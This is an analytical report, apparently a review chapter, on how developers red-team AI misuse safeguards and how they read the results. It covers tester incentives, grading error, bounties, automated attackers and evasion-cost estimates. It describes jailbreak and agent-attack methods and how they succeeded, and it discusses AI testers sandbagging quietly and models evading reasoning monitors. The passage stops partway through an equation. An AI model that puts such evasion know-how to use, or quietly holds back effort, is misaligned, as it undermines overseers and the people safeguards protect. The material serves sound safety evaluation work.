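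*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) divides a campaign into four steps: choose the testers, decide which version of the model they will get, give them interfaces and instructions, and turn their findings into evaluations. Ideally, each area of testing starts from a hypothesis about "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what".

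Much of this advice concerns finding new risks, and OpenAI often gives testers open-ended instructions for this purpose. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can speak, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice. For more structured exercises, OpenAI may fix the subjects, threat models and reporting format in advance. Ahmad and colleagues also say that red teaming needs "externally specified thresholds", because an exercise cannot establish how much risk is acceptable.

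*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) follows the institute's five steps and sets out the conditions under which a red-team result would support a claim about risk. The test requests must represent the route to harm. The safeguards in the test must be no stronger than the deployed ones, and the testers must be at least as able, well resourced and motivated as the attackers they stand in for. The model must also behave in the test as it would in public use.

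These conditions are meant to make the testers' task at least as easy as a real attacker's. If they hold, the effort the testers need is a cautious estimate of the effort an attacker would need.

### The threat model and the requests

In the example safety case, the attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. A developer could make its safeguards look stronger by testing them against this novice and then describing them as secure against "attackers" in general, even though the test would provide little evidence about their security against a well-funded group.

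Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a threat model for a measurement must specify what counts as success, which requests attackers are likely to make, and what resources and information attackers have. Clymer and colleagues propose that experts write requests that cover every stage of the route to harm, in the proportions a real attacker would need. Studies of how much a model helps novices can inform those proportions.

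A list of only blatantly dangerous questions would probably make the safeguards look stronger than they are, because classifiers recognize those questions most easily. Testers should be as free as a real attacker to reword a request or split it up, as long as they obtain the information originally sought.

Poorly chosen requests can also make a model look less safe than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large comparison of jailbreaks. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's rules for only one of the ten requests about political activities. Seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed.

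Real questions about weapons can be dangerous to share, so a developer may replace them with milder ones. It then has to show that its safeguards treat both kinds alike. If the classifiers block the milder questions more strictly than the real ones, the test overstates the protection.

The team that builds the safeguards should not see the 40 requests, or it may tune the safeguards to them and leave the rest of the subject poorly protected. SecureBio, which evaluates AI models for biological risk, takes similar precautions with its private tests. It withholds solutions and scoring details from developers, reports only summary statistics and forbids training on any part of its evaluations.

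### The safeguards under test

Developers may offer the same model to different customers with different safeguards. If Juniper has strict classifiers on its public website and looser ones for businesses, testing only the website will make the product look safer than it is. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report separately for each major way they deploy a model, rather than once per model.

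Timing matters too. Ahmad and colleagues note that results from an early model may no longer apply to the finished system.

The exercise should also include the software that connects the safeguards to the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic exercise in which one tester appeared to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the harmful answers, but a bug let users receive up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) afterwards. A test of the classifier alone would have missed the bug.

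The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) says developers test safeguards both individually and together. Individual tests locate a weakness more precisely, while combined tests give a better picture of the deployed system. Calculating the combined result from the individual ones can be misleading. If refusal training and a classifier each stop 90 per cent of attacks, they will together stop 99 per cent only if their failures are independent, and a disguised request that gets past one may well get past the other.

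Clymer and colleagues recommend a separate test for account bans. If the company kept banning its testers, they would spend less time looking for jailbreaks and the results would vary more. In the main exercise, the company therefore leaves their accounts open, tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty for each ban. A different red team works out the size of the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the company's identity checks. If a new account takes five hours to obtain, a tester who worked for 30 hours and triggered four bans is counted as having spent 50 hours.

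The penalty also gives testers a reason to avoid detection, as a real attacker would. Some ways of getting an account are illegal, so experts have to estimate how much time they would save an attacker. If the company ignored those methods, it would overestimate the protection that bans provide. GovAI finds that current evaluations focus largely on model-level safeguards, so access controls and monitoring get less attention.

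Patching raises a similar difficulty. The company in the example updates its safeguards every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks. A tester who finds a universal jailbreak could use it on every request in an afternoon, whereas a novice would have other work to do between questions. In the test, the company therefore patches after every three fulfilled requests, or after 24 hours if that comes sooner. This means the safeguards adapt faster in the test than in deployment. Clymer and colleagues still call the change conservative because they assume a novice cannot benefit from more than three answers a day. If attackers can usefully collect many answers at once, the test overstates how well the safeguards work.

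### The testers

A developer can make its safeguards look strong by choosing weak testers. Clymer and colleagues propose hiring contractors with a record of evading safeguards and adding a public competition to bring in a wider range of approaches. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, so the two groups are less likely to share blind spots. It also recommends giving the red team advantages, because a real attacker might put in much more effort than the red team.

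The choice of testers can change the conclusion. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in an Anthropic bounty programme tested one version of the company's classifiers and found no jailbreak that got fully detailed answers to all the target requests. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

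Testers also need whatever a real attacker could use, including published jailbreaks, other AI models and a cash budget. If the company plans to describe its safeguards publicly at launch, the testers should have that description beforehand. Ahmad and colleagues point out that access through the programming interface (API) lets testers automate their attempts, while testing the ordinary product more closely reflects how people will use it. Testers with only the ordinary product would underestimate an attacker who could write a program to try thousands of variations.

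Short exercises can miss failures that appear only after many attempts. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmful requests to an older open model without a jailbreak. According to a grader that checked for specific and convincing help, none of the requests succeeded when made once, but half did when made 100 times.

Pay influences both how hard testers work and what they look for. Clymer and colleagues suggest paying contractors a wage plus a bonus for success, and dropping those who do much worse than their peers. Anthropic raised its top bounty to $35,000, paid extra for more detailed answers and paid less for attacks that worked on fewer requests. This scheme suits a search for universal jailbreaks, but it gives testers less reason to report narrow ones that an attacker might combine.

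A failed attack is evidence of strong safeguards only if the tester was really trying. Testers should therefore hold no shares in the developer, because a successful attack could delay a release from which they would profit. Ahmad and colleagues say that independent testers reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest, but acknowledge that early access to a model can give outsiders an advantage in research or business. A tester who wants to keep that access may be reluctant to embarrass the developer.

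### Training on the testers' attempts

Suppose Juniper's testers find 12 successful attacks. The company trains its classifiers on them, repeats the attacks and reports that all 12 now fail. This shows that the company has dealt with those attacks, but it is weak evidence about attacks the testers never thought of. If the same testers try new attacks, those may fail because the classifiers have learned the testers' habits, and the public will include people who approach the problem differently.

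In the example safety case, the developer does not train its safeguards on the testers' queries, except through the patching process it will also use after release. This exception makes sense because patching is one of the safeguards under test.

This rule conflicts with a common purpose of red teaming. Ahmad and colleagues recommend building repeatable tests from the testers' prompts, and OpenAI used red-teaming findings to strengthen its image generators before release. A developer should fix the faults it knows about, but once it has trained on the testers' attempts, it needs a fresh exercise, preferably with new testers, to measure how well the repaired system resists attack.

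### Grading partly helpful answers

Many answers fall between a refusal and full help, so Sharma and colleagues compared each answer with what an unguarded model would give. For each request, a language model turned the unguarded model's answers into a checklist of important information, and an automated grader counted how many of the items appeared in the answer the tester obtained.

Cunningham and colleagues use the same approach. An answer passes if it earns at least half of the unguarded model's score, and a "strong pass" requires three quarters. They call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it produces passing answers to more than five of eight requests.

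The pass mark can make safeguards look stronger than they are. An attacker who got 40 per cent of the information on every request would have no passes, but might still have learned something useful. Clymer and colleagues keep the partial scores, from 0 for no help to 1 for an answer as helpful as the pre-mitigation model's. A developer using their method must still decide what score counts as fulfilling a request.

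A long, confident answer may also contain mistakes, because the attack can impair the model. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a graduate-level science test fell from 74.2 per cent to 32.3 per cent under one attack and 49 per cent under another. Graders who give credit for the right terms on a checklist could miss an error that makes the instructions useless, and so underestimate the protection.

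Clymer and colleagues describe three ways to handle what testers know about the correct answers. The most realistic is to withhold the answers and penalize wrong submissions heavily, since a novice would lose time by acting on bad information. Their example instead lets testers see their scores and resubmit without penalty, perhaps once every five minutes. The most cautious is to tell testers the answers in advance so that they can recognize and correct the model's mistakes, but the developer must then stop them from feeding the answers to the model and having it repeat them.

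Automated graders can disagree widely about the same attacks. For one group of attacks, Nguyen and colleagues measured a success rate of 96.0 per cent with a grader that counted any answer without a familiar refusal phrase as a success. The rate was 2.7 per cent with a language model that checked whether the answers were specific and convincing. Many of the answers neither refused nor helped. For another attack, a developer relying on a trained classifier alone would have reported complete protection, because the classifier recorded no successes in 150 cases, while the language model recorded 56.

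When graders disagree in this way, someone has to compare them with human judgement to find out which is right. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) does this for six graders on two sets of answers. The best one, JADES, divides a request into weighted sub-questions and scores each separately. Its verdicts matched human judgement on 92.3 per cent of the answers in one set and 95.2 per cent in the other. JADES's creators had also built one of the sets, but JADES performed best on both.

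Graders that gave a single overall verdict did worse, especially on the set without refusals. When one such grader counted answers in that set as successful jailbreaks, people agreed with it only 65 per cent of the time. Human judgement has limits too. Ahmad and colleagues warn that as models improve, people will need more expertise to judge how dangerous an answer is.

Chouldechova and colleagues show how a grader's errors distort the measured success rate:

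measured rate = (share of real successes detected × true success rate) + (share of failures wrongly counted × true failure rate)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the grader correctly judges 80 per cent of the answers from each. But the measured success rates are 60 and 46 per cent, because the grader tends to make different kinds of mistake on each system. A developer comparing old safeguards with new ones could mistake such a difference for an improvement. The researchers recommend reporting the grader's error rates separately for each system and type of attack.

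### The record

For a claim about effort, the most useful record shows how many requests each tester had gotten the model to fulfill after each hour of work. A developer can use it to estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. The record should include the testers who failed and any time penalties for bans.

Ahmad and colleagues ask testers to record their prompts, the model's answers, the type of harm, a risk rating and the reasons for the rating. They suggest that developers disclose which versions people tested and when, the subjects covered and the testers' backgrounds. These disclosures would help readers understand the findings, but they don't include the hours testers worked, and readers can't tell how much effort an attack required without them.

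The hours testers spend on attacks are difficult to measure. For Anthropic's earlier exercise, Sharma and colleagues used usage logs to estimate a total of 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic's later exercises relied on testers' own reports of how long an attack took to develop. An overestimate makes safeguards look stronger, because the same few successes appear to have taken more work.

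Measuring success per query has a similar weakness. Cunningham and colleagues report successful attacks per thousand queries, but exclude queries from users whom the classifiers refused 5 per cent of the time or less, because some of those users may have joined for other purposes. Including those queries would have lowered the rate. The rate also falls when testers send more hopeless queries, so it is hard to compare exercises whose testers worked differently.

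Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers often describe success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. The developer then often cannot correct errors in design or grading unless it has kept detailed records of individual attempts.

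## Expert testers, public bounties and automated attackers

"Extensive red teaming" in a safety case may mean very different kinds of search. Specialists with inside access can spend weeks on a single weakness. A public bounty attracts hundreds of people with different ideas, and an automated attacker can make hundreds of thousands of attempts. Each method leaves a different record, which a developer can use to support only some claims.

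### Specialists with inside access

In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked the safeguards of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two separate exercises.

CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could access during a session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then found a way around those protections, and the complete attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

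Finding this attack took expertise in both conventional computer security and AI. A team with only one of these skills might have stopped when the flaws looked harmless, and its report would have made the product seem safer than it was. However, the exercise concerned an outsider attacking an innocent user, so it provides little evidence about whether a malicious user could get help with a weapon.

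The UK institute worked on that second problem. From May 2025 it searched for universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's biology safeguards, including those on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, internal policies on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations. OpenAI also switched off account bans and some other safeguards so the institute could attack the remaining ones separately. The two teams met about once a week, and the institute attacked the safeguards again after OpenAI strengthened them.

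The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some described faults in the product's configuration that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. Others led OpenAI to retrain its classifiers or change how it enforced its policies. OpenAI gives no repair times for these faults, so the one-business-day figure applies only to the two flaws CAISI found.

Towards the end, the institute could still find universal attacks on the full moderation system, but only with sophisticated techniques and after setting off many warnings. OpenAI infers that its monitoring would probably flag a real attacker and eventually lead to a ban. Since the testers did get through, this is evidence for a claim about how hard the system is to evade. But OpenAI did not publish how many hours the institute worked or how many warnings it set off. Because bans were switched off,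 the exercise also could not show when a ban would have stopped the testers.

OpenAI mentions more than 5,000 hours of other testing across three campaigns against its biology safeguards. Such a total shows serious effort, but not how quickly the best testers succeeded or whether they needed longer in the third campaign than in the first.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access. The government testers received models with protections ranging from none to the full set, along with design documents and a list of known vulnerabilities. They could also see the classifiers' scores, which showed how close a failed attack had come to succeeding. They found several universal jailbreaks. One led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because patching that jailbreak alone would have left similar ones open. Anthropic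 does not report the number of flaws, the hours of work or the repair times, so its account supports the claim that testing improved the safeguards but not an estimate of how strong they became.

The announcements from UK AISI and NIST, the US standards agency, added little detail and referred readers to the companies' posts. The main public accounts of these tests therefore come from the companies whose products the governments tested.

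Inside access also makes the results harder to interpret. OpenAI says that some of the failures the institute found would be much harder for malicious users to discover. This is probably true, and makes the institute's findings less alarming. By the same reasoning, it would be more reassuring if testers with so much help found no failures than if outsiders found none. A developer should decide how to account for the access before the exercise, for example by having a second team attack without it. Otherwise the developer can cite the testers' advantages as reassurance if they find nothing, and as a reason to dismiss their findings as unrealistic if they succeed.

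Anthropic's more recent system cards cover attacks on cyber safeguards more fully than attacks on biology safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, concludes that the less restricted Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic therefore added further biology and chemistry classifiers to Fable 5, the public version. The card has a section on attacks against the cyber safeguards by Anthropic's staff, the UK institute, bounty participants and other outsiders, but no matching section for biology. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reported that the new model had the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. Earlier tests of those safeguards remain relevant only if the newer model is no easier to jailbreak with them in place.

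### Anthropic's bounties for universal jailbreaks

A bounty programme searches more widely than a small expert team because it pays for results and lets each participant choose an approach. For their first large test of Anthropic's classifiers, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 actively took part. They received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with a top prize of $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer.

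None of the 113 reports met that standard, though nine answered more than six questions. When the graders required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, none answered more than five.

The results for individual questions are less reassuring. At the half-detail standard, the hardest question had four successful reports and the easiest had more than 30. Together, the testers got answers that met this standard for all ten questions, although nobody found one method that worked on all of them. The bounty supports Anthropic's narrow claim that universal jailbreaks were hard to find, but it does not show that the classifiers would withhold the information from a group whose members shared their methods.

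The prototype also achieved this result by blocking much harmless use. It would have refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Anthropic's public website, so the company could not have released it in that form. Anthropic later produced a version that raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. To show that this version was about as robust, the company used 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 86 per cent of the time against an unguarded model and 4.4 per cent against the guarded one.

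Bounties are cheaper per hour than expert testers. Anthropic paid out $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours of work, or about $20 an hour, while the Financial Times reported that GPT-4's expert testers were paid about $100 an hour. The difference is mainly due to bounty participants who win nothing and so work unpaid. They have less reason than a contractor on a wage to keep going after a week of failure, so an hour of bounty work may represent less determined effort than an hour of an expert's time.

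In February 2025, Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week and challenged participants to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Participants made more than 300,000 attempts and spent about 3,700 hours in total. Four of them got the model to answer all eight questions, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

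The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways, so a real attacker would probably take longer. An automated grader told participants immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left its classifiers unchanged all week, although it would normally update them as it detected attacks. Still, the public found in one week what the invited testers had not found in two months. The two exercises used different questions and feedback, so the results do not show which difference mattered most.

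Anthropic reports 339 participants, and its chart shows the same number passing the first question, so the count seems to leave out everyone who failed that question. If so, the success rate among everyone who tried was lower than four in 339.

### Comparing one bounty with the next

Cunningham and colleagues report four campaigns against successive versions of Anthropic's classifiers. A high-risk vulnerability is again one that yields passing answers to more than five of eight questions, and a universal jailbreak yields passing answers to all eight.

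| Classifiers under attack | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the request | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious conversations to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | None |
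| The version for public use, whose first stage reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | None |

Testers found 0.019 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts in the first campaign and 0.005 in the last. The overall decline is encouraging, but the final drop is based on very few discoveries. If the final version were no better than the one before it, and every attempt had the same small chance of success, testers who made 198,000 attempts would still find one vulnerability or none about half the time.

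Different measures also give different rankings. Testers found vulnerabilities in the third system at almost the same rate per attempt as in the second, but needed less time on average to find them. A developer that wants to claim improvement should choose its measure before it sees the results.

For the last two systems, Anthropic raised the top prize to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave participants the old questions and their marking schemes for practice. These changes probably made the testers more effective, so the true improvement could be larger than the measured one, but they also make it harder to estimate how much larger.

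The final campaign took about 1,736 hours, and its one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. A claim about how much effort evasion takes needs evidence like these figures and the 27 and 100 hours from the earlier campaigns. But the figures cover only the people who succeeded, and most are the testers' own estimates.

Anthropic now also runs a continuing programme, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which pays for universal jailbreaks against its deployed products, tests whether its monitoring can detect vulnerabilities, and encourages people to report jailbreaks already in circulation. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes an earlier round that offered up to $25,000 for attacks on an updated version of the classifiers. A continuing bounty can supply evidence after release, when the results of a single exercise are already out of date.

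### OpenAI's stricter definition of success

OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten biology and chemistry questions from a new chat without triggering moderation. It also offered $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answered using several prompts. The smaller prize gave people a reason to combine narrow jailbreaks, an approach that Anthropic's bounties rewarded less.

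OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions to five and covered the model only in Codex Desktop, an application for programmers. Its terms mentioned no fixed prize for a combination of prompts, although OpenAI could still make smaller awards for partial success. In July, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) turned the scheme into a continuing private programme and doubled the top prize to $50,000.

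Under OpenAI's terms, an attack that gets every answer but triggers moderation does not win the top prize. This rule makes sense if moderation reliably leads to a ban, but otherwise it excludes attacks that would work in practice. A report that nobody won the prize would therefore be weaker evidence about the model's refusals than the same report from a bounty that pays for answers alone.

Participants in OpenAI's programme must sign a non-disclosure agreement. This can prevent successful jailbreaks from spreading, but it also means outsiders must rely on OpenAI to publish how many people took part and how long they worked. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell from a $50,000 prize how hard anyone tried to win it.

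### Disputes over cyber jailbreaks

A developer can write a short list of questions about biological weapons that the model must not answer. Cybersecurity is harder because attackers and defenders often make the same requests. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that a public bounty on Fable 5's cyber safeguards drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. Participants found two jailbreaks that worked only on particular tasks, but no universal jailbreak.

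Days after the release, Anthropic and an outside researcher disagreed about whether the researcher had broken the safeguards. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that Anthropic had concluded that Fable 5 did not produce some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* similarly concludes that a bypass reported by Amazon unlocked a behaviour the safeguards should have blocked, but only for routine defensive work. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks that technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. That figure is little evidence of how well the safeguards would block other techniques.

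To make such disputes easier to settle, Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks. Reviewers score four things: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. The total gives a level from 0 (for information only) to 4 (critical). Reviewers may raise the level if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but may not lower it.

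The scale measures danger relative to the tools available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. This would have been a severe jailbreak before anyone else could find the flaw, but today it would score 0 because every scanner detects it. This is a sensible way to assess uplift, but a developer may report fewer severe jailbreaks than the year before either because its safeguards improved or only because public tools did.

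The system card for Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a jailbreak rated critical on this scale. This is a weaker claim than saying the model has no universal jailbreak, since it could still have one that scored 3. Anthropic also wrote the scale and applies it to its own product, though it is asking governments and other companies to help revise the scale.

### A competition to make agents break their rules

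*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition in which attacks often succeeded. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran it with the UK institute. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 AI agents in 44 realistic settings. An attack succeeded when an agent broke a policy it was supposed to follow, for example by releasing private data or carrying out a forbidden financial transaction.

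Participants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 (about 3 per cent) succeeded. Nearly all the agents broke most of the policies within 10 to 100 attempts. A determined attacker could easily make that many, though a developer could make the 3 per cent rate sound low. Larger and more capable models were not much more resistant than others.

Because participants attacked many companies' models under the same rules, the competition supports comparisons that a developer's private bounty cannot. It also produced a large set of working attacks that researchers could try on other models. However, getting an agent to violate a policy is often much less serious than extracting help with a weapon, so these success rates cannot replace evidence about biology safeguards.

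### How an automated attacker works

An automated red team usually consists of three parts that work in a loop:

1. An attacker model writes a request or a plan for a conversation.
2. The target, meaning the product under test with its safeguards, responds.
3. A judge, usually another model, scores the response.

The attacker sees the score, changes its approach and tries again until the judge reports a success or the attempts run out.

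Sharma and colleagues gave a model descriptions of known jailbreaking methods and asked it to produce new attacks. This can generate many variations quickly, but they may stay close to ideas people already had. An attacker model with ordinary safety training may also refuse to take part, so Sharma and colleagues used one without it.

Red-teaming results can be wrong if the system tested differs from the public product. The test version may lack account bans or run an older classifier. Models also answer the same request differently on different occasions, so a successful attack may be hard to repeat, and a single refusal may be weak evidence that the model would refuse again.

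The judge can mistake a failed attack for a success or a success for a failure, and sometimes it refuses to grade. The automated grader in Anthropic's public demonstration refused to grade about 1 per cent of all submissions and 10 per cent of the submissions for one question. Anthropic found that regrading the refused submissions, with some extra processing, would have changed the result for 0.26 per cent of all submissions. Human participants often noticed the problem and ran the grader again, but an automated attacker might treat the refusal as a failed attack and move on.

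False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose an automated attacker makes 10,000 attempts and ten of them succeed. A judge that detects 90 per cent of the successes and wrongly counts 1 per cent of the failures as successes will report about 109 successes, and an expert will have to read them all to find the nine that are real. The attacker may make this worse by learning to write requests that produce useless answers the judge counts as successes.

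Missed successes are harder to correct. If the judge gives a partly successful answer a low score, the attacker may abandon an approach that would have worked after a few more changes. Checking the reported successes will not reveal this error, because the attack was never completed. The developer would also need people to check a sample of the failures, especially those that came close to succeeding.

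### What automated attacks have found

Automation lets a developer cover many more subjects than a bounty with eight or ten questions. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories and made hundreds of thousands of attempts with four families of automated attack. A human team could not attempt that many requests in a reasonable time. However, for a safety case about one kind of weapon, testing that subject in depth matters more than covering the other nine categories.

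Anthropic's own automated test of Fable 5 examined one subject, offensive cyber tasks, in more depth. According to SC Media, the attacker had 400 turns to make the model carry out a task and could return to an earlier point in the conversation whenever the safeguards blocked it. It succeeded 5.4 per cent of the time, compared with 56.6 per cent against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. Being able to go back favoured the attacker, since each block might bring a real user closer to a ban. However, most of the tasks were simple. Anthropic said it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic tasks.

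Part of that improvement comes from blocking more requests. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to refuse many harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, and directs security professionals to Opus 4.8 for work that could serve either attack or defence. Fable 5 would therefore be harder to misuse even if its classifiers were no better at distinguishing harmless requests from dangerous ones.

Safeguards can look even better in a test without an adversary. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, a benchmark of tasks that involve attacking a web browser's code, the model's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs. The model did not try to disguise what it was doing, and it worked for an average of 27 turns before the safeguards flagged it. This is good evidence that the classifiers recognize undisguised attacks, but it does not show how they would perform against someone trying to evade them.

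Developers can also store attacks by people and replay them automatically. Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work they had not used to train the classifiers, and the best version of one classifier that needs little computing power let about 1.4 per cent of the attacks succeed. Replaying the same attacks lets developers compare many designs in a day, but they cannot learn from it what the testers would have tried next once the new design blocked them. The researchers warn that relying only on synthetic tests can lead to overfitting, where safeguards do well on the test cases and poorly on others, and they recommend regular testing by people as well.

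### Strong models as red-teamers

More capable models can find attacks that a simple loop would miss. In 2025, government testers built a system that repeatedly modified a less effective jailbreak of Anthropic's safeguards until it was universal. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. By 2026, developers routinely used models this way. OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment around its training runs, and Anthropic trained Fable 5's cyber classifiers on attacks generated by its automated red-teamers.

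After training its classifiers on these attacks, Anthropic needs different attackers to measure how well the classifiers work, just as it would after training on attacks by people. Another company's model, for example, may attack in ways the training attacks didn't cover.

Strong models can also attack the monitors that read an AI system's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. OpenAI found that models in its GPT-6 Astra class could evade these monitors, mostly in tests where they were instructed to. This was successful red teaming of the monitors because it revealed a weakness, but it also means that a developer cannot fully rely on such monitors to tell whether an AI tester is doing its job.

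An AI tester might hold back without saying so, because red teaming requires it to build attacks and it may have been trained to avoid causing harm. The developer would easily notice an open refusal. But if the model quietly made less effort, the developer would see fewer successful attacks and might conclude that the safeguards had improved. If a model that could find 20 weaknesses at full effort found only 12, the developer would have no record of the other eight.

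Running more copies of the model would not solve the problem, because they may all hold back for the same reason. A thousand failed attempts would then look like independent evidence when they are not. In a group of 20 people, a few who have lost interest may matter little if the others keep working.

A developer can check for this by planting weaknesses in a test copy of the safeguards and measuring how many the model finds. It can also describe the same task to the model in different ways, and compare the model's results with those of human experts or another company's model. None of these checks is conclusive. A model that recognizes a planted weakness as a test, for example, might work harder on it than on the real safeguards. But unless a developer has measured how often the model finds known weaknesses, it has little basis for treating the model's failure to find attacks as evidence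 of safety. The attacks that the model does find are still useful, whatever its motives, because people can confirm that they work.

### The methods compared

| Method | Coverage | Realism | Repeatability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists with inside access | A few weaknesses in depth, including faults in configuration | Skills like those of a strong attacker, but more information than most attackers have | Low, because results depend on the team | High for each tester, plus the time of the developer's staff |
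| Bounty for invited testers | Many approaches to a short list of questions | Fairly high, though prizes determine which attacks people look for | Moderate, if the questions and prizes stay the same | About $95,000 for 4,720 hours in Anthropic's first programme |
| Open demonstration or competition | The widest range of people and ideas | High in variety, but participants get faster feedback than real attackers | Low, because a different crowd may come next time | $55,000 for about 3,700 hours in Anthropic's demonstration |
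| Automated attacker | Thousands of requests, often with variations on known methods | Depends on the attacker model and on whether the test includes bans | High, if the developer keeps the same models and settings | Mainly computing, plus experts to check the judge |
| Replay of stored attacks | Only attacks that people have already found | Low, because the attacker cannot adapt | Very high | Very low once the attacks exist |

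## From red-team results to an estimate of risk

A developer may know how many hours its testers needed to get past the safeguards without knowing whether that is long enough. According to AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, developers need a measure of how well safeguards work and a limit on that measure for each level of risk.

Some results are easy to interpret. Experts can judge safeguards adequate without further calculation if evading them takes an attacker more time than the AI's help would save, and inadequate if evading them takes ten minutes. For results in between, the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues includes a way to convert hours of attack into expected harm per year, which is the average harm across possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood. The developer compares this figure with a threshold, for which it must first choose a number because frameworks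 usually describe levels of risk in words.

### Evasion-cost curves

The calculation starts with each tester's hourly record of fulfilled requests, plotted as an evasion-cost curve. If one of Juniper's testers gets an answer every five hours, that tester's curve rises steadily and reaches all 40 requests after 200 hours. Another tester might get nothing for 60 hours, then find a universal jailbreak that the company's patches fail to stop, and finish the list in a day.

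The developer adds the time that attackers would have lost to account bans, which moves each curve to the right. It then pools the curves into one distribution of attackers' times and extends this beyond the 40 requests in the test, because a real attacker may need hundreds. At the first tester's pace, 400 requests would take 2,000 hours. The second tester would need little more time for 400 requests than for 40. If the developer extended the average of the two in a straight line, it would greatly overestimate the protection against someone who finds a universal jailbreak.

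Clymer and colleagues recommend continuous testing after release, partly because it is hard to extrapolate reliably from one round of tests to the next. To learn more from rare successes, they suggest that when only one tester finds a jailbreak, the developer could make several variations of it, give each to a different tester and see how well patching works.

Testers may take the requests in any order, so they can begin with the easiest. A real attacker needs answers in roughly the order the work requires, so letting testers choose the order should make the safeguards look weaker than they are. For a less cautious estimate, the developer could group the requests by stage and have testers work through the stages in sequence.

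### The uplift model

The developer next estimates how the lost time affects an attacker's chance of success. Clymer and colleagues call this part of the calculation the uplift model. It covers attempts of more than two weeks by the novice in their threat model, and it uses these quantities:

- a is the expected number of attempts per year.
- D is the expected damage from each successful attempt.
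- t is the time an attacker puts into an attempt, and f(t) is the probability density of t, which describes how common short and long attempts are.
- p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. It has three versions: p_none with no AI assistant, p_pre with the pre-mitigation assistant, and p_post with the safeguarded one.
- Q is the number of hazardous requests an attacker makes per day with the pre-mitigation assistant.
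- E(r) is the total time an attacker spends evading safeguards to get r requests fulfilled.

Only E(r) comes from the red team. Threat experts estimate a, D, f(t) and p_none. They also estimate p_pre and Q, partly from tests of the model's dangerous abilities.

In each of the three situations, the expected harm per year is:

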